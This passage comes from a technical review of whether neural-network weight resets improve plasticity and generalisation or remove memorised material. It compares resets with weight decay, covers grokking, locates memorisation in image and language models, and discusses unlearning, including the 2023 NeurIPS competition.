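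*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* shows how this problem can affect newer work. It tests resetting small weights once, just before fine-tuning an image model on a new dataset, with default training settings throughout. The smallest network's accuracy on photographs of textures rose from 57.9% without a reset to 60.4% with the best of twelve kinds of reset. That was the network's only statistically significant gain across three datasets.

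### Why weight decay overlaps with shrinking

Shrink-and-perturb makes the weights smaller all at once, while weight decay does so a little at every training step. If η is the learning rate and d is the strength of the decay, then each step, ignoring the gradients, changes a weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − ηd) × old weight

After n steps, the weight has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηd)ⁿ. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99995. The number of steps needed to reach 0.4, the default shrink factor in these experiments, is

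n = ln 0.4 / ln 0.99995 ≈ 18,300

CIFAR has 50,000 training images. With 125 images per step, as in these experiments, an epoch takes 400 steps, so 18,300 steps take about 46 epochs. A run with five stages shrinks the weights by the same factor every 40 epochs, so the two methods shrink weights at a similar rate.

This is only a rough comparison. Zaidi and colleagues used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. If the decay passes through the momentum, it acts about ten times faster and reaches 0.4 in under five epochs. A declining learning rate slows the decay. Gradients also push the weights up, so in practice they settle where growth and decay balance.

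The measured weights fit this explanation. The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of a network's weights. Without weight decay, the norm grew throughout ordinary training. Shrink-and-perturb repeatedly reduced it, and the final norm was close to that of ordinary training with weight decay. When every method used weight decay, all the networks ended with similar norms.

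The results from the grid of settings support the same conclusion. The derivation implies that the speed of shrinking depends on η times d. Three combinations in the grid have a product of 0.00005, although their learning rates range from 0.01 to 0.1. Ordinary training scored between 77.3% and 77.9% with all three, at or near the best result in the grid.

Smaller weights can matter even when they leave the network's answers unchanged. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel out the scale of the weights before them. Shrinking those weights has no effect on the output, but it makes each later update larger relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this with an effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is

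effective learning rate = η / (weight norm)²

Multiplying the weights by 0.4 raises the effective learning rate by a factor of 1/0.4², or 6.25. Weight decay also keeps it high by preventing the weight norm from growing.

Weight decay does not explain the whole overlap, however. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, Zaidi and colleagues used weight decay and a declining learning rate but no augmentation, and shrink-and-perturb still raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.7%. The advantage disappeared only when they added augmentation (69.7% with resets, 70.8% without). Weight decay also cannot always replace a reset. Anand and colleagues found that embedding resets preserved structural in-context learning, while stronger L2 regularisation did not.

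### Training with wrong labels

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from the same paper. Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 20% or 40% of the training images, left the test images unchanged, and kept all the protections. The table shows test accuracy with 40% random labels.

| Dataset | No resets | Shrink-and-perturb | Shrink-and-perturb with distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
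| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 29.3% | 42.2% | 45.7% |

Layerwise resets also helped, and did slightly better than shrink-and-perturb on both CIFAR datasets. The benefit grew with the share of random labels. On Tiny ImageNet, shrink-and-perturb gained about 8 points with 20% random labels and 13 with 40%.

Zaidi and colleagues suspect that the order of learning explains the gain. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples early and mislabelled ones late. A reset returns the network part of the way to an earlier state, so it keeps relearning the correct examples and has less time to become confident about the wrong ones. If so, training for less time should also help, but ordinary training still did worse than training with resets after they tuned its number of epochs.

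Random labels are a better test than clean data of whether resets discourage memorisation, because a network can fit random labels only by memorising them. With clean labels, memorising unusual examples can improve accuracy on new images, so a reset that weakened those memories might not raise the score. Two networks that both score about 77.5% on CIFAR-100 could also rely on stored examples to different degrees. The results on clean data therefore show that resets are unnecessary for accuracy, but not whether they change how a network reaches its answers.

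The published scores are for test images, so they do not show whether the reset networks memorised fewer wrong labels or memorised them with less damage to everything else. Stronger weight decay might also have narrowed the gap. In the modular addition experiments of Doshi and colleagues, suitable weight decay alone was enough for a network to give correct answers to mislabelled training questions.

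Random labels are also unusual as unwanted information because they are hard to learn. If resets work by favouring what a network learns early, they could strengthen its reliance on an easy surface cue, such as a background colour that predicts the label.

### Grokking and the cheaper solution

Grokking is the late jump from memorising to generalising that Power and colleagues found. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) demonstrates it with modular addition. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training data within a million steps, while its answers to new questions were still close to random. After about ten times as many steps, its accuracy on new questions suddenly rose to 100%.

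Varma and colleagues explain this as a competition between two circuits, or groups of weights that work together, one of which stores answers while the other computes them. Suppose a network trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums on a clock with 97 hours. The circuit that stores answers has to hold about 4,700 of them, whereas the circuit that computes answers has learned the rule and needs no extra weights for each additional sum. The circuit that computes answers can therefore produce equally confident answers with smaller weights.

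The memorising circuit usually forms first because it is quicker to learn. Once the network fits its training data, the error is nearly zero and causes little further change to the weights. But weight decay keeps shrinking them, which shifts the network's answers to the general circuit because it needs less weight. Accuracy on new questions jumps when the general circuit takes over. On this account, weight decay already does what advocates of selection hope resets will do.

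Several experiments support the account. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did not grok without weight decay and showed no sign of forming a general circuit. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) varied the strength of the decay. Below about 0.016, networks mostly kept memorising. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to generalise from 1,090 epochs to 83, but at 10 the network's attention heads all collapsed into the same pattern.

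Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, though. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes networks that grokked modular addition under plain gradient descent while their weights grew. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different reason why unregularised networks often fail to generalise. After memorising its data, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its output scores without changing its answers, which eventually causes rounding errors that stop learning. With an optimiser that blocks this scaling, networks generalised without the usual delay.

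The delay also depends on how training begins. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) turned it on or off by changing the size of the starting weights while keeping the data, network design and regularisation the same. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that, for a simple linear model with weight decay, tuning the training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. They conclude that avoiding it requires no fundamental change to the learning algorithm. This supports the sceptics, at least for tasks where the general solution also needs smaller weights. If a shortcut needs smaller weights than the intended rule, weight decay should favour the shortcut.

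### Tests close to a reset

Grokking tasks would be a good place to test resets, because the general rule is known and it is easy to detect when the model learns it. Nobody appears to have tried shrink-and-perturb on a schedule on these tasks, but two experiments come close to testing the shrinking and the perturbation separately.

For the shrinking half, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first found the weight norm at which an undisturbed network generalises on modular addition. They then took a network that had memorised the task but did not yet generalise, and rescaled all its weights once to set the norm between 70% and 130% of that value. When training continued, the norm soon drifted back to its usual course, and the time to generalise changed by no more than about 15%.

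Holding the norm in place had a much larger effect. If ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which an undisturbed network generalises, then over the range from 0.85 to 1.15,

time to generalise ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

The median time rose from 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 4,077 at 1.00 and 13,426 at 1.15. As the sceptics would expect, the benefit of a low norm could not be distinguished from that of stronger weight decay. A single shrink therefore seems to achieve little by itself, although repeatedly shrinking the weights by a factor of 0.4 is a stronger intervention than any of these one-off changes. The relationship also weakened in networks with layer normalisation, which most language models use.

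The noise in shrink-and-perturb looks more promising than the shrinking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) found that adding fairly large random noise to the weights made networks generalise earlier than they did when trained without weight decay. Swapping weights within the network also did this, as did ordinary weight decay. The noise may therefore be another substitute for weight decay, or it may have a separate benefit. Adding it to training with the best weight decay would help show which.

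Verma re-initialised some attention heads during training, which is a true partial reset. This changed how much the heads later specialised, while a matching limit on the weight norm did not. Random new values can therefore have effects that a change in weight size cannot reproduce. But Verma measured differences between heads after the network had learned to generalise, so the result gives little evidence about whether the reset favoured the rule.

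### Raising the learning rate instead

Lyle and colleagues propose that grokking and learning from changing data depend on the same process, in which a network replaces its existing features. In grokking, those features grew out of the network's random starting weights, while with changing data, the network learned them earlier in training. In both cases, the updates must be large enough relative to the weights to change the network's internal representations.

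Lyle and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 117, training on 20% of the pairs. Most networks fitted their training data within about a thousand steps. Networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their original norm generalised rapidly across repeated runs, while networks with unconstrained weights needed strong weight decay to do so. In a version with normalisation layers, raising the learning rate to 0.01 could trigger grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

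This may explain why restarting the learning rate did not help Zaidi and colleagues' networks without weight decay, although shrink-and-perturb did. The weights in those networks kept growing, so the restart raised the effective learning rate less than the nominal one. When Lyle and colleagues stopped the weights from growing, a restart closed the warm-starting gap on CIFAR-10. Networks that had started training on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images all reached the same final accuracy. The restart changed the network's features noticeably less when the weights could grow.

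The same approach worked on Atari games. For agents that trained lightly on their data, performance dropped after each increase in the learning rate, as it does after a reset, but it recovered faster and ended higher in most games. But a single gradual decline in the learning rate did about as well. When agents trained more heavily, repeated increases made some of them unstable, and stopping the increases after ten cycles gave the best results.

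Truong and colleagues dispute that the effective learning rate is what matters in grokking. Raising the weight norm by about half made their networks take 19 times as long to generalise, whereas an eightfold change in the learning rate changed that time only about twofold. If only the ratio between learning rate and norm mattered, the learning rate should have had the larger effect. The disagreement has limited bearing on the case against resets, because an engineer can control both weight norm and learning rate without erasing any weights.

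### Language models and the default setting

The sceptics' argument assumes that training is well tuned, which may not be true of language models. Many developers use a weight decay of 0.1 in pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. Results after fine-tuning were best with a pretraining decay of 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a model trained on 140.

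Developers usually choose settings such as weight decay by the error at the end of pretraining, which can lead them to the wrong value. In the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the pretraining error, from 2.609 to 2.621, yet the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between a model's error on its training text and on new text, a sign that it had memorised less. The main experiments included no resets, so they do not show whether resets or stronger decay preserves plasticity better, but they do show that comparing resets with the default decay would be unfair to ordinary training.

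A larger model might not need either remedy if size alone preserved the ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese at first, because practice with other languages helped, but eventually every model got worse at it.

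The decline began later in larger models, approximately according to

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. The second figure is for a model more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment, so it is a rough guide at best.

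The three smallest models tested also lost plasticity when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model lost it more slowly than it had when the languages switched. The effects were small, often a percent or two, and all the models used the default weight decay of 0.1. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest stronger weight decay and several kinds of reset as remedies, but did not test them.

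*FIRE* includes a test of resets in language-model pretraining. The researchers trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, then continued on a mixture of that text and a broader collection of web pages. Before the second phase, they either left the model unchanged, reset it completely, applied shrink-and-perturb, or applied their own method, FIRE. The full reset did worse than no reset, even when long training in the first phase had left the original model worse at learning the new text. Erasing what the model knew about language hurt more than the restored plasticity helped. Shrink-and-perturb did better than no reset, and FIRE did best.

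FIRE replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other:

W_new = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. If W stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by 0.2, W_new stretches both by 1 but leaves the directions unchanged. The method uses no randomness, so it is a reset only in a loose sense. It restores the even scaling of a good initialisation while changing the weights as little as possible.

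This is some evidence that a partial reset can help a language model more than ordinary continued training does. However, it comes from one small model and one change of data, and the gain was measured by error on held-out text, which does not show whether the model relied more on general rules. It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain if the first phase had used the stronger weight decay that Han and colleagues recommend. In image experiments, the researchers compared FIRE with a penalty that pushes the weights toward the same even scaling throughout training. The penalty often slowed learning, so a single adjustment between phases may have a practical advantage over constant regularisation.

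Resets could also make tuning easier. A developer can try 25 combinations of settings on a small image classifier, but not on a full-sized language model. In Zaidi and colleagues' experiments, shrink-and-perturb made accuracy less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay, and FIRE worked in the language experiment without tuning of its own. A reset might therefore be worth using on a large model even if a perfectly tuned run would do as well without it.

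## Whether memorised material sits where a reset can reach it

A masked reset can target memorised answers only if they depend on weights that the general algorithm can do without. The engineer also needs a way to find those weights, either from a rule of thumb such as "reset the later layers" or from measurements of the network. The later-layers rule comes from image classifiers, but more direct tests on image classifiers contradict it. In language models, the apparent location of memorised material varies with the task, the model family and the method used to find it.

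### Prediction depth in image classifiers

The case for later layers rests largely on prediction depth, which Zhou and colleagues used to choose which layers to reset. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced the measure. An image's prediction depth is the earliest point in a network from which the most common label among similar training images stays the same as the network's final answer. Suppose the labels for one photograph at five successive points are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, and the network answers "dog". The prediction depth is the fourth point, because the label stays "dog" from there on.

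Across three types of network and four datasets, low-depth images tended to be typical members of their class. Networks learned them earlier in training, and networks trained on different subsets of the data usually predicted the same class for them. Mislabelled and confusing images had a high depth. When Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the early layers tended to place a mislabelled image in its original class, and only later layers gave it the wrong label.

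Later layers could even turn correct answers into wrong ones. For 100 unseen images, the full network was right 25% of the time, while the label found at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time. Baldock and colleagues chose these images as extreme cases of one kind of difficulty, so the gap would be much smaller for ordinary images.

Prediction depth shows where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the network stored it. An early layer could pass on an unusual detail of a mislabelled photograph, and a later layer could turn that detail into the wrong label, so the memorised answer would depend on both layers. The training method also affects prediction depth. A network trained with a loss that did not reward confident answers separated its training images into classes only in the last layers.

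### Resetting one layer at a time

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) more directly tested the view that memorised material sits in later layers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They trained image networks with wrong labels on 10% of the images, then altered one layer or block of layers at a time.

They first rewound a layer to an earlier point in training and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on the mislabelled images had stayed below 20% until the 30th of 50 epochs, so a layer from before then should contain little memorised material. Yet rewinding a final layer that far barely reduced the network's accuracy on those images. The layers where rewinding did reduce it varied with the network and the dataset, and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

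In a test closer to a real reset, they returned one layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. A failure to recover them would be harder to interpret, because the retrained layer might have settled on a different solution.

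In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) found a similar spread in language models. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the examples. They then replaced chosen layers, either by resetting them to their pretrained values and retraining them on the correctly labelled examples, or by copying them from a model that had never seen the wrong labels. Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 layers.

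The early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the first and middle layers mattered most for judging whether a film review is positive. Deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalised well.

Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models they had forced to memorise in two known layers. Replacing layers identified the right place almost every time, while gradients and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity picked a correct layer only a little over 60% of the time. The artificial set-up suited the replacement methods, but the result is still a reason to trust them more than measures of internal activity, such as prediction depth.

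Resetting later layers can work even if they hold no more of the memorised material than other layers do. In the freezing experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the benefit came from early layers having to work with many different sets of later layers, a mechanism that doesn't depend on where the network stores memorised answers.

### A few neurons in many layers

Maini and colleagues found a clearer difference at the level of neurons. For each of 2,000 images, they switched off the most important neurons one by one until the network changed its answer. In most layers, they treated each channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image, as a single unit. Changing the answer took about 5 units on average for a mislabelled image and about 16 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less harm to the network's other answers.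 The critical neurons were spread across many layers in a similar way for both kinds of image.

If memorised answers depend on fewer neurons, they will be more fragile wherever those neurons are. This may explain why resets at random positions can be selective, without the engineer having to find those neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that random damage hurt accuracy on mislabelled digits most, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that random resets did as well as layerwise ones on their toy task.

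An engineer can also decide in advance where memorised material will go. Maini and colleagues used example-tied dropout, which keeps some neurons active for every image and assigns each image a few others that are active only when that image appears in training. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off the image-specific neurons. Accuracy on mislabelled training images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the images the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled. The image-specific neurons would be an obvious target for scheduled resets, although Maini and colleagues only switched them off after training.

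### Recited passages in language models

Studies of language models often measure recitation, in which a model receives the start of a passage from its training data and continues it word for word. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied 64 memorised passages in each of several Pythia models, a public family with copies saved throughout training. They calculated how an update changes the model's error on a passage:

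change in error = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the error on the passage, averaged over the step, and u is the update that training subtracts from the weights. The bars denote vector length. A positive cosine means the update helps the model learn the passage, and a negative one means it undoes some of that learning. The cosine is a sum over all the parameters, so the researchers could calculate each parameter's share.

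The error on memorised passages was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and much of the learning from those passages took place there. Other training data and weight decay also eroded the memory of frequently repeated passages mostly in these layers, which may be why such passages need repetition.

To test whether these parameters mattered, Eichin and colleagues set the highest-ranked ones to zero, leaving out the embeddings. In the model with 1 billion parameters, zeroing about one in 5,000 stopped nearly all recitation. With rankings from later in training, one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller interventions raised the error on other text by less than 0.1. Zeroing the top-ranked embedding parameters damaged the whole model as fast as it stopped recitation. Embeddings therefore seem to be the wrong target for memorised passages, although they were the right one when the shortcut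 was a fact about a single word.

In models of up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head was almost enough to stop recitation of the memorised passages. Without one head in the first layer, a model could recite only six of them, though its error on other text rose by about 0.25. The head probably does something that reciting any of the passages requires, since it seems unlikely that one head stores so many unrelated passages. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

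Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, which covers Pythia and a similar family, GPT-Neo. They disabled attention in one layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself. In a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, doing this in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced recitation and barely affected benchmark scores. Doing it in early layers damaged the model's general abilities.

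The two results may be compatible. Disabling attention in an early layer disrupts every later layer, so Menta and colleagues' method cannot reveal a few weights in that layer that matter mainly for memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues searched for such weights individually. This suggests that a whole layer is too coarse a unit for resets in the lower part of a language model.

The pattern also differs between model families. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families and removed attention heads one at a time. In the two models they examined most closely, the heads that mattered for reciting many kinds of text were most common in the early-middle layers. Beyond that point, their number fell steadily in Pythia-12B, while OLMo2-13B had more of them in its middle and later layers. Models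 of different sizes in the same family had similar patterns, but no pattern was common to all families. An engineer might therefore develop a mask on a small model and use it on a larger model in the same family, but would have little reason to expect it to suit a model from another family.

### Keeping what general ability needs

An engineer can find the parts of a model that general ability needs and remove the rest, without having to look for memorised material. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for attention heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing the 729 heads they found, out of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, reduced the number of passages the model recited from 5,540 to 473. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation slightly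 more but raised perplexity to 147.

Searching with a different benchmark gave a different set of heads, and removing those also cut recitation sharply, so no single set of heads seems to hold the memorised passages. The model kept its performance on the kind of text used to select the heads, but it may not do so on other tasks.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of abilities in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature here means how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. Some directions are very steep for a single memorised passage, but they differ from passage to passage, so each is nearly flat when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter for many inputs stay steep on average, and those are the ones to keep.

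The method works on one weight matrix W at a time. From about 20 million tokens of text, the researchers calculated two tables, one showing which inputs to the matrix tend to occur together and the other doing the same for the gradients at its output. The main directions of these tables (their eigenvectors) are v_j for the inputs and u_i for the gradients, with strengths μ_j and λ_i. They split W into components along these directions:

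W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

estimated curvature of component (i, j) = λ_i × μ_j

The method keeps the components with the highest curvature, in descending order, until they make up 60% of the total curvature, then sets the rest to zero. For example, multiplying gradient strengths of 4 and 1 by input strengths of 3 and 1 gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total of 20, so the method sets the other three to zero.

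Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a rival method that trains on examples of what to forget, the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The edit also raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

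| Task | Performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The loss in mathematics suggests that the edit may damage general algorithms as well as memorised material. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little else uses. If the second is right, average curvature separates weights by how widely they are used, not by whether they hold rules or memorised answers. A correct procedure for carrying digits would then look expendable if little of the sample text involved arithmetic.

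The method also worked on an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. Before the edits, the classifier gave 81.6% of the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. After edits to its first and last layers, it gave only 3.5% their wrong labels and 66.5% their true ones. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The best layers to edit again included the first as well as the last.

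### Scoring weights before a reset

Merullo and colleagues delete components from a finished model and do not retrain it. Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz (2023), in *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn*, use a similar idea to choose a mask for resets during training. Their method, LURE, is for networks that receive data in instalments. Before each new instalment, it scores every weight on a sample of the current data:

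score of weight j ∝ |θ_j × ∂L/∂θ_j|

Here θ_j is the weight and ∂L/∂θ_j is how quickly the error L changes with it. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were removed. A weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.05, so the smaller weight counts as more important. LURE keeps a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, and redraws the rest at random.

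The table gives test accuracy for an 18-layer network that kept access to all earlier data. The CIFAR images arrived in eight instalments and the images from Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, in three.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued training | 89.5% | 63.0% | 81.4% |
| Fresh start each time | 92.2% | 64.5% | 82.9% |
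| Shrink-and-perturb | 91.8% | 64.5% | 80.8% |
| Later-layer resets | 91.4% | 67.0% | 82.1% |
| LURE | 93.3% | 69.6% | 85.5% |

Choosing weights from the data therefore beat two rules that do not use the data. But the accuracy figures do not show that LURE spared general rules and removed memorised answers. Its score may not distinguish the two, because it is computed on examples the network has just trained on, so a weight that holds a memorised answer to one of them may look important. Maini and colleagues found that mislabelled images, though only 10% of their data, contributed as much to the gradients during training as all the correctly labelled images. Scoring the weights on held-back examples might reduce this problem, because memorised answers help little on those examples.

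Another option is to score weights by their contribution to memorisation itself. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measure memorisation by training two models on separate halves of a dataset. For each token in the first model's half, they calculate

advantage = log p(token, first model) − log p(token, second model)

where p is the probability that a model gives to the token. Both models can learn patterns that run through the whole dataset, so a large advantage points to something the first model learned from particular records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use this measure as a penalty during fine-tuning. But it also has a gradient for every weight, so an engineer could put it in place of the error L in LURE's score and reset the weights that contribute most. The price is a second model, which would be expensive in pretraining.

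### Useful knowledge that no rule can supply

Even an accurate mask for memorised material would remove things a language model needs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a job applicant's portal number, which was determined by details in the application through a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned to work out the numbers and memorised almost none, but when it was too hard to learn, they memorised the number that went with each name. Many ordinary facts also have to be memorised, such as the name of a company's chief executive, because nobody can work them out from general principles.

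Merullo and colleagues found that the curvature edit generally reduced the model's accuracy most on facts that appear least often in training text. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

Retraining after a reset could widen this gap. Common facts and much-repeated passages would soon appear again in the training data, but a fact that occurs only a few times might not. A model reset late in training would then lose many of its rare facts but relearn frequently repeated text. Early resets should cause less of this loss, because most of the data is still to come. They may also do less to prevent recitation, since the model could memorise the same passages again from later data.

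An engineer working on a language model has little reason to copy the later-layer rule from image classifiers. There is better evidence for using a mask of individual weights, chosen from measurements on the same model family. Tests of reasoning or overall prediction error could easily miss the harm this mask does, so the engineer would also need to test arithmetic and rare facts. Supplying the relevant text may make up for some of the lost facts, because the edited OLMo model still answered questions well when given such text.

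## Whether resets remove knowledge or only hide it

Resetting the right weights can still leave memorised material recoverable. Maini and colleagues reset a layer and retrained it only on correct labels, but the wrong labels the network had memorised came back. Unlearning research studies this problem most directly, because it aims to remove something from a finished model and many of its methods include resets. Results so far suggest that mild resets mostly hide what a network knows, and that thorough erasure requires repeating a large share of the original training.

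### Two aims of unlearning

Unlearning can aim to match a model that never trained on certain data. This suits privacy requests, such as a person asking a company to delete their photographs. The company could remove those photographs (the forget set) and train a new model on the remaining data (the retain set), but that would take about as much compute as training the first one. Unlearning methods try to reach a similar result with less compute.

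A model that matches the retrained one may still do well on the forget set. A network trained to estimate people's ages can often estimate the age of a face it has never seen. In the competition described below, networks retrained without the forgotten faces still put 85.6% of those faces in the right age group.

The other aim is to remove an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, so that it does not return quickly. The model should fail on the forget set, but this is not enough, because anyone who has the weights could restore the ability with further training. A relearning test measures how fast the unlearned model's performance recovers when it is fine-tuned on the removed material.

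A test of relearning speed needs a comparison model that has the same general abilities but never saw the removed material, because fast relearning may not come from hidden knowledge. A model that can add will probably learn to multiply faster than one that knows no arithmetic, even if it retains nothing from earlier lessons in multiplication. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, since a network that has lost plasticity would be slow to learn anything. Measuring how fast it learns something unrelated would help rule this out.

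### The 2023 competition

A public competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, drew 1,121 teams in 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and analyses the leading entries. The organisers trained an 18-layer network to sort faces into ten age groups. Each team had to make the network forget certain people, whose images made up about 2% of the training data, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

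The scoring follows a formal definition of the first aim. Training involves chance, so both retraining and unlearning can produce many different networks. An unlearning method meets the definition for given values of ε and δ if, for every set R of possible networks,

Pr[retrained network is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned network is in R] + δ

and the same holds with "retrained" and "unlearned" swapped. When ε and δ are both close to zero, nobody can reliably tell which process produced a given network.

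Comparing all the weights of many networks is impractical, so the organisers compared outputs. They produced 512 unlearned and 512 retrained networks and recorded how confident each one was in the correct age group for each forgotten face. They then searched for the simple threshold rule that best separated the two groups. If the rule mislabels a share a of one group and a share b of the other, the estimate for that face is

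ε = max[ ln((1 − δ − a) / b), ln((1 − δ − b) / a) ]

Suppose δ is small enough to ignore. A rule that is wrong 40% of the time for both groups gives ε = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A rule that is wrong only 10% of the time gives ln 9, or about 2.2, which means much worse unlearning. The points for a face halve with each step of 0.5 in ε, so the second face earns a sixteenth as many points as the first. The average over all forgotten faces is the forgetting score F, and the final score also takes account of lost accuracy:

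final score = F × (retain accuracy ÷ retrained network's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy ÷ retrained network's test accuracy)

### Erase, then repair

Triantafillou and colleagues examined seven of the eight highest-ranked entries. Most first damaged the network to erase the faces it was meant to forget, then repaired it by training on the retained data. Six of the seven damaged it by re-initialising weights or adding random noise to them.

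| Entry | How it erased |
| --- | --- |
| Amnesiacs | Redraws the first layer and the output layer |
| Sun | Redraws the output layer, then repeatedly adds noise to randomly chosen layers |
| Forget | Redraws a random set of layers, over several cycles |
| Kookmin | Redraws 30% of the convolutional (pattern-detecting) weights, chosen by their gradients |
| Seif | Adds noise to the convolutional weights |
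| Sebastian | Redraws the smallest 99% of the weights |

The exception, Fanchuan, trained the network to give every age group equal probability when shown the faces it was meant to forget. The other six all damaged weights outside the last few layers, which fits the evidence that memorised answers are spread through a network.

Sebastian, which the organisers describe as pruning 99% of the weights, had the best forgetting score but lost the most usefulness. Plain fine-tuning on the retained data, with no erasing step, had the worst forgetting score. The fine-tuned network was correct on 93.6% of the faces it was meant to forget, compared with 85.6% for the retrained networks. Sebastian also performed by far the best when Triantafillou and colleagues applied the methods to a set of handwritten characters without changing any settings, so its forgetting was not specific to the faces.

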